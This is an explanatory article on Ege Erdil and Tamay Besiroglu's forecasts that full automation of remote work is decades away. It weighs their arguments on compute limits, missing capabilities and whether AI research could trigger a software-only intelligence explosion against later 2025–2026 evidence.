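# Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's case that AGI is decades away but growth could then explode

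## What Erdil and Besiroglu predicted, and how the headline changed it

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are AI researchers with an unusual pair of forecasts. They expect it to take decades for AI to be able to do all the work that people do on computers, and they expect the world economy to grow far faster than it ever has once AI can replace human labour. They argued for both in a three-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 17 April 2025. Patel titled the episode "AGI is still 30 years away", although neither man said 30 years when he asked them for a date. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a person can do with their mind.

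Patel had recently interviewed Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superhuman AI within a few years. He presented the new episode as a contrast to that one. He also disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, the company his guests had just founded. This gave him an interest in Mechanize's publicity, but a company that sells automation would be unlikely to ask for a headline saying automation is three decades away.

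In this dispute, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a median, the date the milestone is equally likely to come before or after. Erdil and Besiroglu preferred milestones narrower than AGI, chiefly the drop-in remote worker, an AI that can take over any job a person does entirely by computer. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has grown so quickly that people measure the growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and Besiroglu put the past decade's growth at nine or ten of them. A software-only singularity is a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted it would happen, partly because they see research talent and computing power as complementary inputs, so adding more of one soon stops helping if the other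 stays fixed. They did expect explosive growth, which means an economy growing about 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for AI, while tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard for it.

### Epoch AI, Mechanize and Google

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that measures the capabilities of AI models and the computing power behind them, and makes forecasts from the trends. Erdil was a researcher there, although Patel introduced both men as having run it. The two men left to start Mechanize with a third Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett, a computer scientist by training. According to the job site Welcome to the Jungle, Barnett had worked as a data scientist at the forecasting platform Metaculus.

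Mechanize sells training environments to the leading AI labs. In each one, a model gets a task that simulates real work, such as debugging an application or adding a feature, and a grader scores the result. The lab uses the scores as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from success and failure. The company began with software engineering, but its long-term aim is to automate all valuable work in the economy. Besiroglu said "Our goal is to fully automate work" in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

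The company's founders have since left. In August 2026 Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Mechanize had earlier raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, from August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. Patel (2026) introduced Erdil as a DeepMind researcher in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* on 27 November 2026. It is less clear where Barnett went, since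 Sina wrote only that the founding team had left.

### Where the 30 years came from

The exchange about dates came two minutes into the interview and took less than half a minute. Patel asked when his guests expected a drop-in remote worker. Erdil said maybe around 2045. Besiroglu called himself a little more bullish, but said the answer depends on whether the AI has to do everything people can do remotely or just most of it. Erdil said he meant "literally everything". On that definition, Besiroglu told Patel to take five years, or 20 percent, off Erdil's forecast. That puts his own date at 2040, or at 2041 if he meant 20 percent of the 20 years then left until 2045.

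The figure of 30 years came from Patel's next question. He listed what AI had achieved in the previous two years and asked why full automation of remote work should take "another 30". Erdil gave his reasons but didn't challenge the number. Counted from April 2025, 30 years runs to 2055, which is ten years after Erdil's date and about twice as far away as Besiroglu's. Patel used the figure again in a chapter heading, as "another 3 decades", but in the show notes he credited both guests with "2045+" timelines. That is closer, though the plus sign treats Erdil's central guess as a minimum, and Besiroglu's date is earlier than 2045.

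Erdil had used Patel's number himself, however. When he and Barnett compared their timelines on Epoch's own podcast in March 2025, Erdil gave "maybe 30 years" for an AI able to do any job that people could in principle do remotely. A few weeks later, he dated very nearly the same milestone to 2045. Patel may have had the earlier figure in mind, or he may just have rounded up.

It is harder to say why Erdil's own estimate fell by ten years between the two conversations. He said "maybe" before both numbers, and much of the difference is probably due to speaking loosely. The shorter figure is more likely to be his considered view, because he repeated it in writing nine days after the interview. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median at about 20 years until the full automation of remote work.

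He also gave roughly a 30 percent chance that full automation would come within ten years. With even odds by 2045, that leaves about 20 percent for the decade from 2035 to 2045 and 50 percent for everything later. Someone who reads "still 30 years away" as a schedule would not guess that he saw almost a one-in-three chance of it happening by 2035.

Patel's title changed the milestone as well as the number. Many people would call a system that did nine-tenths of all remote work AGI, but it would still fail Erdil's test, and the last tenth could take years. Besiroglu raised this distinction before committing to anything, but the dates that followed were all for "literally everything", and neither man gave a date for the easier milestone in that exchange. The 2045 date is therefore compatible with much of what other forecasters would call AGI arriving well before then.

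### The forecasts side by side

Erdil had been giving dates in public since at least November 2023, when he discussed timelines on the forum LessWrong with Kokotajlo and another AI forecaster, Ajeya Cotra. In the March 2025 podcast, he recalled that Cotra's timelines had been about a third as long as his own, and Kokotajlo's about a tenth as long. The table lists the central forecasts that he, Besiroglu and Barnett gave for automation or growth, with the calendar year each implies.

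| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Implied year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI that could do any job people could in principle do remotely | 40 years | 2063 | His recollection in Erdil and Barnett |
| March 2025 | Erdil | The same | Maybe 30 years | 2055 | Erdil and Barnett |
| March 2025 | Erdil | US or world growth above 5% a year, for a couple of years running | 35 years | 2060 | Erdil and Barnett |
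| March 2025 | Barnett | Growth above 5% a year, as above | 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 | Erdil and Barnett |
| March 2025 | Barnett | Growth of 30% a year | 20 years, perhaps slightly more | 2045 or a little later | Erdil and Barnett |
| 17 April 2025 | Erdil | AI that does "literally everything" remote | Around 2045 | 2045 | Patel |
| 17 April 2025 | Besiroglu | The same | Five years or 20% sooner than Erdil | 2040 or 2041 | Patel |
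| 26 April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years | 2045 | Erdil |
| 27 November 2026 | Erdil | "Full automation" | 2040 | 2040 | Patel |

Several of these dates are for different things. A growth forecast includes a capability forecast and adds further uncertainty, as Barnett explained when he gave his. Even if AI matched humans at everything and ran cheaply, he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that growth of 30 percent a year would follow. At 75 percent, the middle of that range, the chance of such growth by a given year is at most three-quarters of the chance that the AI exists by then, so growth reaches even odds only when the AI has reached odds of two in three. This pushes Barnett's median for growth out to 20 years or more, while his median for the capability stayed at 10 to 15 years or less. He and Erdil therefore disagreed, even though Barnett gave 2045 for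 explosive growth and Erdil gave 2045 for remote work.

The latest figure, 2040, also needs care, because Patel did not define "full automation" when he reported it in his summary of a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. If the phrase covers only remote work, Erdil's date moved five years closer in 19 months. It may instead cover all work, including physical labour, and Patel's next words, about robots folding laundry at roughly human speed, slightly support that reading. In that case Erdil was giving an earlier date for a harder milestone, so the underlying shift is larger than five years. On either reading he had become more bullish. Only a narrower meaning, such as the full automation of AI research, would undermine that conclusion, and it seems the least natural reading.

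The forecasts for remote work alone had already moved earlier twice, from 2063 to 2055 to 2045. Barnett pressed Erdil on this pattern in March 2025, suggesting that if every revision shortens a timeline, the next revision is predictable and the forecaster should make it now. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to detect a bias. That was a reasonable reply at the time, but it has become less convincing with each revision since. If anything, a forecast should move later as years pass without the event.

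### Three misreadings

Erdil and Besiroglu were not AI sceptics, though they doubted short timelines. Erdil said that most people in the world would consider his 20-year median quite aggressive, and contrasted it with the view of economists such as William Nordhaus, who thought transformative AI might be more than a century off. In the interview he also rejected a method he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, which extrapolates from the small share of the economy that AI has automated so far and gives an answer of centuries. He and Besiroglu also founded a company to automate every job, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought AI was overrated.

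Erdil and Besiroglu also weren't speaking for Epoch AI. They had left it by the time the interview appeared, and Erdil's view had never been typical there. Barnett told Erdil on the podcast that Erdil had the most conservative timelines of anyone at Epoch, and Erdil wrote in an April essay that many of his colleagues expected full automation much sooner. The confusion is understandable, since Epoch published that essay in its newsletter nine days after Patel had introduced Erdil as a founder of Mechanize.

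Mechanize's founders also disagreed about timelines. Barnett believed his own forecasts were close to the most aggressive at Epoch, so the company brought together the two ends of the group's range. Erdil's median date for growth above 5 percent a year was more than twice as far away as Barnett's. Barnett compared the gap between them to the gap between himself and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was then talking about two or three years. Barnett and Erdil did agree on how AI would change the economy. Both thought most of its value would come from enormous numbers of AIs doing ordinary jobs, and only a small part from brilliant AI scientists, but Barnett expected AI to automate those ordinary jobs sooner.

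## Why they put full automation of remote work around 2045

In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu argued for a long timeline by counting the major capabilities AI had gained and those it still lacked. Over the previous ten years, AI had learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota, then to use language fluently, then to reason abstractly and write code. In that time, developers had raised training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude. AI had therefore gained about one major capability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute. He thought that to do remote work, AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act as an autonomous agent, and understand images and sound as fully as people do.

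He also doubted that compute could keep growing so fast. Based on the limits on energy and chip production, he estimated that it could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output. A commenter on Sharmake's Effective Altruism Forum repost of Erdil's essay pointed out that some of the growth so far had come from chip makers switching their factories from other customers to AI companies. That can only happen once, and Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5 percent, so giving AI all of it would multiply its supply by 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude.

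### How much depends on the count

Neither guest calculated a date from these figures in the interview, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. At the old pace, three missing capabilities would take nine years and arrive by 2034. But they would also need nine orders of magnitude more compute, and only three or four remain, enough for about one capability. This is a reason to expect a delay, but we can't estimate its length from compute alone.

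Better algorithms could fill the gap, because they get the same result from less compute, but Besiroglu left them out of his count. In *You Better Mechanize*, a reply to the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that compute efficiency was improving rapidly and that developers were finding new abilities through better training methods. He was right that a count of compute alone is incomplete. But better algorithms also helped produce the earlier capabilities, so anyone who includes them in a forecast has to count their past contribution too, and that raises the estimate of how much progress each capability takes.

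The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that 3.5 orders of magnitude of compute remain, that developers use up one a year, and that compute then stops growing. It also assumes that better algorithms triple the productivity of compute every year, which is worth about half an order of magnitude. The figures are illustrative, and neither guest gave one for algorithms.

| Capabilities still missing | Old pace simply continues | Algorithms count from 2025 on | Algorithms count before and after 2025 |
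|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2030 | 2036 |
| 3 | 2034 | 2036 | 2045 |
| 4 | 2037 | 2043 | 2055 |

Three missing capabilities give exactly Erdil's date in the last column partly by luck. Still, his forecast can survive Mowshowitz's objection about algorithms. Its weak point is the number of missing capabilities, which nobody has an objective way to count. Each one adds nine or ten years in that column, while an extra order of magnitude of compute saves only about two. Besiroglu treated reasoning, coding and mathematics as a single capability. If they count as three, AI gained five capabilities in ten years, and the next three should take six years at the old pace instead of nine. The list of missing capabilities could also grow. Learning was not on Besiroglu's list, but Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still thought that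 models lacked basic abilities to learn and that this held them back at work.

### Moravec's paradox and the travel agent

Counting capabilities this way treats them all as equally hard. Erdil and Besiroglu suspected that the remaining ones were harder, based on an evolutionary reading of Moravec's paradox. Advanced language emerged perhaps 100,000 years ago, and chess is far more recent. Humans have had little time or evolutionary pressure to become good at either, which makes human performance easier for machines to match. Perception, movement and the pursuit of goals have been evolving for much longer. Erdil's best example was Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could probably have explained to a player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there itself for 48 hours.

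Patel replied that long-term planning separates people from other animals, so it too is a recent skill, and by the same reasoning AI should acquire it soon. Erdil rejected the premise. He thought animals already pursue long-term goals, and that humans instead gained language and culture, which let them learn from much better data. Mowshowitz found this absurd. His stronger objection was that people remember when a machine fails at something that looks easy, but forget all the easy-looking things that turned out to be easy. This is a fair criticism of the paradox as a general law. The evolutionary version does better because it predicts which skills will come late, and AI did prove famous theorems before it could fold laundry at human speed. But folding laundry isn't remote work, and it is less obvious that office work relies heavily on ancient skills.

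Patel also suggested that models might need only what Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls "unhobbling", which means removing the practical limits on an intelligence that already exists. Turning a language model into a chatbot took about 1 percent more compute, and reasoning seemed to take nearly as little, so perhaps agency would too. Besiroglu answered that the last step looks small only because so much had to be built first. In 2015, building a reasoning model would have meant training on tens of thousands of chips and tens of trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read. He allowed that agency might look simple in hindsight three to five years later. Mowshowitz asked what would happen next if it did. His question is a good one because an AI that already reasons well and becomes a competent agent by 2030 would have few obvious things left to learn before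 2045.

The guests answered that jobs are bundles of tasks. Erdil said that booking flights and hotels, the work people associate with travel agents, takes up little of their time, so automating it would not automate the job. Mowshowitz had OpenAI's o3 model break the job into six parts and then made his own estimates. He thought AI was already good at searching for trips and working out what customers want, and that it could manage the data, payments and compliance by 2026. Negotiation looked harder to him, mostly because hotel staff might refuse to deal with a machine.

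He concluded from this that the subtasks are highly correlated, so an AI that learns some of them will probably learn the others soon after. He also concluded that an employer doesn't need AI to do all of them. If AI does nine-tenths of the work of ten people, one person can do the rest and the other nine lose their jobs. These points don't refute a date for automating "literally everything", since a single hard subtask can delay that, but they make the date a poor guide to when remote workers will feel the effects.

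### Which trend to extrapolate

Erdil argued in his April 2025 essay that no existing trend can be extrapolated directly to full automation. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and labour's share of the US economy has moved so little that extrapolating it puts full automation a century or more away. Mowshowitz compared this reasoning to citing the low number of Covid cases in February 2020, since a small share means little when growth is exponential. Erdil also thought the century estimate was wrong, and preferred to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips.

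Erdil first estimated how much revenue full automation would imply. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and he put the world total at about $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, its annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. As a precedent, he cited internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

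Erdil overstated his case when he wrote that the 30 percent wasn't essential because any slowdown would lead to a timeline of several decades. Spending would have to double between seven and eight times to get from the roughly $100 billion spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 to $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes a year and growth then falls by 10 percent with each doubling, the increase takes about 11 years. It takes 18 years if growth falls by 20 percent, and more than 30 if it falls by 30 percent. The calculation is crude, since the last figure overshoots Erdil's own median, but the rate of slowdown matters a great deal.

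Another objection under Sharmake's repost was that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies put into AI, not the work they get out of it. The AI labs' revenue is a better measure of that work, and it has grown faster than Erdil expected. In April 2025, he estimated the whole industry's revenue at the low tens of billions of dollars a year. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. Erdil had said he would be surprised if the industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years, and over the first 15 months it grew faster than that.

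His essay also gave a separate estimate of 20 years, based on the compute needed to run AI once it exists. He expected AI to have little advantage over people at the last tasks it learned. He wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at research on the web. AI would therefore need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced. In 20 years, spending of $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations per second, about ten times his estimate for all human brains.

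This argument has a gap because it starts with the brains of remote workers and ends with everyone's. Erdil put the world's stock of Nvidia data-centre chips at 4 × 10²¹ operations per second in late 2024, so he was assuming it would grow tenfold every four and a half years. At that rate, AI would match all human brains around 2040. If remote workers are a tenth of humanity, AI would match their brains around 2036.

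### Longer tasks and real work

Patel preferred a trend from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Patel said this length was doubling every seven months, which would bring AI to tasks that take people a month or a year by 2030. Erdil objected that METR's tasks, unlike real research, had to be compact and self-contained, with clear scores. A person who did well on them would probably be a good researcher, but an AI could do equally well and still lack skills that every person has.

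Other forecasters had already challenged Erdil's view of how fast AI would progress. In their 2023 discussion, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 4 years away, Cotra estimated 13 years, and Erdil estimated 40. In later comments on the discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. Cotra said that performance on tasks that take a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. Erdil conceded that progress in mathematics and growth in revenue had been two or three times faster than he expected, but thought agency and coherence over long tasks were still roughly on trend.

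METR's trend then sped up. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that models would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, as described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will reach tasks that take a working year by mid-2028.

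The extrapolation may not be reliable. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Erdil's complaint about the tasks has also held up better than his view of the pace. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that they match what a newcomer could do rather than what someone who knows the project could. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried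 six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's internal data on real work, both at an 80 percent success rate. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer, which is only about five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure was growing much more slowly than the extrapolation, and if that persists, the lag will keep getting longer.

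AI looks more capable on the Remote Labor Index, which takes freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often an AI's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already written down what they want. Even so, such a large rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with agency being decades away.

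### What would have changed their minds

Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but he didn't think this would mean much. Mowshowitz said he had already seen Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, book one.

Besiroglu set a harder test. He would revise his views substantially if AI could download an arbitrary new game from the online shop Steam and finish it without having trained on it. AI hadn't passed by November 2026, when Erdil told Patel he expected it to beat any game on Steam in 2027. AI may be close to passing. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the best models scored under 1 percent when it launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Commercial games are much longer and often need quick reactions. Still,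 passing Besiroglu's test in 2027 would fit his old figure of one major capability every three years better than it would fit a long delay.

He said $500 billion in revenue would also change his mind, but $100 billion, which he gave OpenAI about a 40 percent chance of reaching, wouldn't change it much. The $100 billion that Todd reported was for OpenAI and Anthropic together, so it doesn't quite meet even the lower figure. If their combined revenue doubled every year from there, it would pass $500 billion in late 2028.

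Kokotajlo had looked for a test that would separate his view from Erdil's much sooner. He has ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code, and he asked when AI could replace the engineers he would need to run them. He thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. Models now finish week-long software tasks, so Kokotajlo looks likely to be right.

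The guests' remarks about mathematics have aged worst. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting to a mathematician, or even a small connection between fields that would suit a Sunday magazine. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million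 lines to 76,000. In doing all this, AI very likely found at least one connection of the kind Erdil had not seen.

Inventing a concept is different from proving a theorem, though. Reinforcement learning works so well on proofs because someone has already stated the theorem and a computer can check the proof. The value of a new concept becomes clear only when other people find uses for it, often years later. Besiroglu made much the same distinction in 2025, when he said that models could solve problems taken out of their context but were bad at choosing which directions to pursue. METR's failed evaluation designs suggest he still has a point. The new proofs may well contain ideas that mathematicians will use, but a computer check can only confirm that the theorems are true.

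## Why they doubted that AI research alone would set off an explosion

A date of 2045 for automating all remote work would matter much less if AI automated AI research first. In the scenario Patel described to his guests, AIs find ways to run the same model with less computing power. A company could then run more copies on the chips it already has, and the extra copies would find further efficiency gains. Experiments would also need less computing power, because a training run that once required a huge cluster would require only a small part of one. Besiroglu estimated that GPT-4o was maybe 100 times cheaper to run than the original GPT-4 at the same capability. If each round of efficiency gains leads to a bigger one, the result is a software-only singularity.

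Besiroglu accepted the logic of the argument but doubted that the numbers would support an explosion. New ideas might become harder to find faster than the number of AI copies grew, and research needs chips to run experiments as well as researchers to plan them. Erdil thought that automating research would take more skills than people assume, for much the same reasons that he did not expect AI to automate remote work until 2045.

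### When one improvement pays for the next

Past discoveries make researchers more productive, but researchers also make the easiest discoveries first. Economists have a standard growth model that combines the two effects, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a version of it to AI. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then:

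growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and it falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Once AIs do all the research, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth keeps speeding up if λ/β is above 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is lower. This ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At 1.2, doubling the effort yields 2.3 times as many AI researchers, which is more than enough to sustain the growth rate. At 0.8, it yields only 1.7 times as many, so growth slows.

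Besiroglu called the estimates of this ratio "a bit ambiguous", and they still are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 from computer chess. Davidson and Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated 1.2 from computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.89 from language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Language models are the most relevant field, so the later evidence slightly favours the loop.

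These figures assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, also modelled the transition to that point. Tasks that people still have to do slow down the rest, so an explosion also requires AI to take over those tasks quickly. Using METR's task lengths, Tadepalli estimated that this would probably happen fast enough. The case was weaker for efficiency, where the ratio was 1.07. Of 200,000 simulations that drew their inputs from the published ranges, 49 percent ended in an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability, and it depends largely on the rate of efficiency progress, which is poorly measured. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. The simulations also leave out the compute that experiments need, which was Besiroglu's other objection.

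### What a fixed stock of chips does to the loop

How much that objection matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output. If σ is the elasticity, K is compute and L is research labour, the usual formula with equal weights is:

research input = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At an elasticity of exactly 1, this becomes the square root of K times L. The table shows what happens if labour rises 1,000-fold with compute fixed, and if compute falls to one thirtieth with labour fixed. Both inputs start at 1.

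| Elasticity | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Research input with one thirtieth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | 2 times | 6% |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times | 10% |
| 1 | 32 times | None | 18% |
| 2 | 266 times | None | 35% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand AI researchers for every human one would not quite double the pace of research. The ceiling on the speedup can be high even when the elasticity is below 1. At 0.9 it is 512-fold, although 1,000 times the labour would speed up research only about 17-fold.

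Limited compute can stop the loop even if it sets no ceiling on research input. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research input rises only with the square root of labour, so λ/β must exceed 2 for growth to speed up. None of the central estimates above is that high. If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

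Besiroglu's evidence that research needs chips was mostly historical. Traditional software had improved by about 30 percent a year, roughly as fast as hardware. AI software improved at a similar pace until the deep learning era, then sped up just as developers began using far more compute. Important new methods tended to come from labs with many chips rather than from universities, and many of these methods made better use of hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes text in parallel, and FlashAttention runs a central step of the transformer more efficiently.

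Patel doubted that the correlation was causal, because OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute, and he thought Anthropic had done something similar to OpenAI. Erdil answered that either of two complementary inputs can be the bottleneck, so a badly run lab can waste its chips and lose to a smaller rival. That explains Patel's examples but makes the historical evidence harder to use, because almost any ranking of labs would fit. FlashAttention is also an awkward example for Besiroglu, because it gets more out of the same chips, and AI researchers would have to find methods like that for the loop to work.

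### Kokotajlo's survey

Patel suggested asking AI researchers instead. Kokotajlo had informally asked some of them how much they would slow down with one thirtieth of their compute. He chose that fraction because he supposed AIs would work 30 times faster than people. According to Patel, the researchers expected to make a third of their usual progress. Progress would then rise with compute to the power of about 0.32, since 30 to that power is about 3.

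Taken at face value, this is evidence against strong complementarity. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the researchers would have kept only 6 percent of their progress. Keeping a third implies an elasticity of about 1.8. If the elasticity is instead 1 and the weights differ, compute gets an exponent of 0.32 and labour gets 0.68, so λ/β has to exceed only about 1.5. The estimate for language models is above that threshold, but the one for chess is below it.

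The survey answers don't determine what would happen in a much larger scale-up, though. If doubling both inputs doubles research input, the researchers' answer implies that 30 times the labour would produce 10 times the research, whatever the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, 1,000 times the labour would produce about 107 times the research. But the same answer also fits an elasticity of 0.5 if compute has only 7 percent of the weight, and then even unlimited labour would produce less than 15 times the research.

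Erdil's more basic complaint was that nobody has cut compute across a whole industry to see what happens. A researcher who loses most of their chips can still learn from people who kept theirs, so individual guesses probably understate the loss if everyone's chips were cut at once. Besiroglu wanted labs to publish results from teams that had received different amounts of compute, though he didn't expect to learn much even from those, because labs rarely give a team a lot of one input and little of the other. He also thought researchers exaggerate the role of clever ideas, sometimes inventing a neat theoretical origin for a method to please reviewers.

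Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid the problem by using data on what the labs had bought. Across 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, easily high enough for the loop. They then assumed that useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do, and counted experiments instead of raw compute. The estimate fell to roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

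Patel's claim that better software reduces the compute that experiments need depends on which of those two results is right. The claim holds if researchers can keep learning from models the size of GPT-4. If each experiment has to keep up with the best current model, better software improves that model as much as it improves the experiments, so the company can't run any more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu couldn't say which result was right, and their data were limited. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024.

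### AI research at the labs in 2026

Patel had also heard from a highly paid AI researcher who said that models saved him four to eight hours a week in areas he knew well, and 24 to 36 in areas he didn't. Erdil was sceptical of such claims in 2025 because he couldn't see the effect in the data, but that scepticism is much harder to defend now.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the current speed-up. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR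 included other labs' models.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Outsiders can check this claim least, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of various bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from training compute as well as better software, so doubling it requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings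 Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of 12 times.

If Anthropic's chips had stayed fixed, this would be strong evidence against a low elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could make software improve even twice as fast. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't cover compute for experiments. Tadepalli used a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. With fixed compute, progress 2.5 times as fast requires more than five times the labour.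 If compute rises in proportion to labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the added compute is counted.

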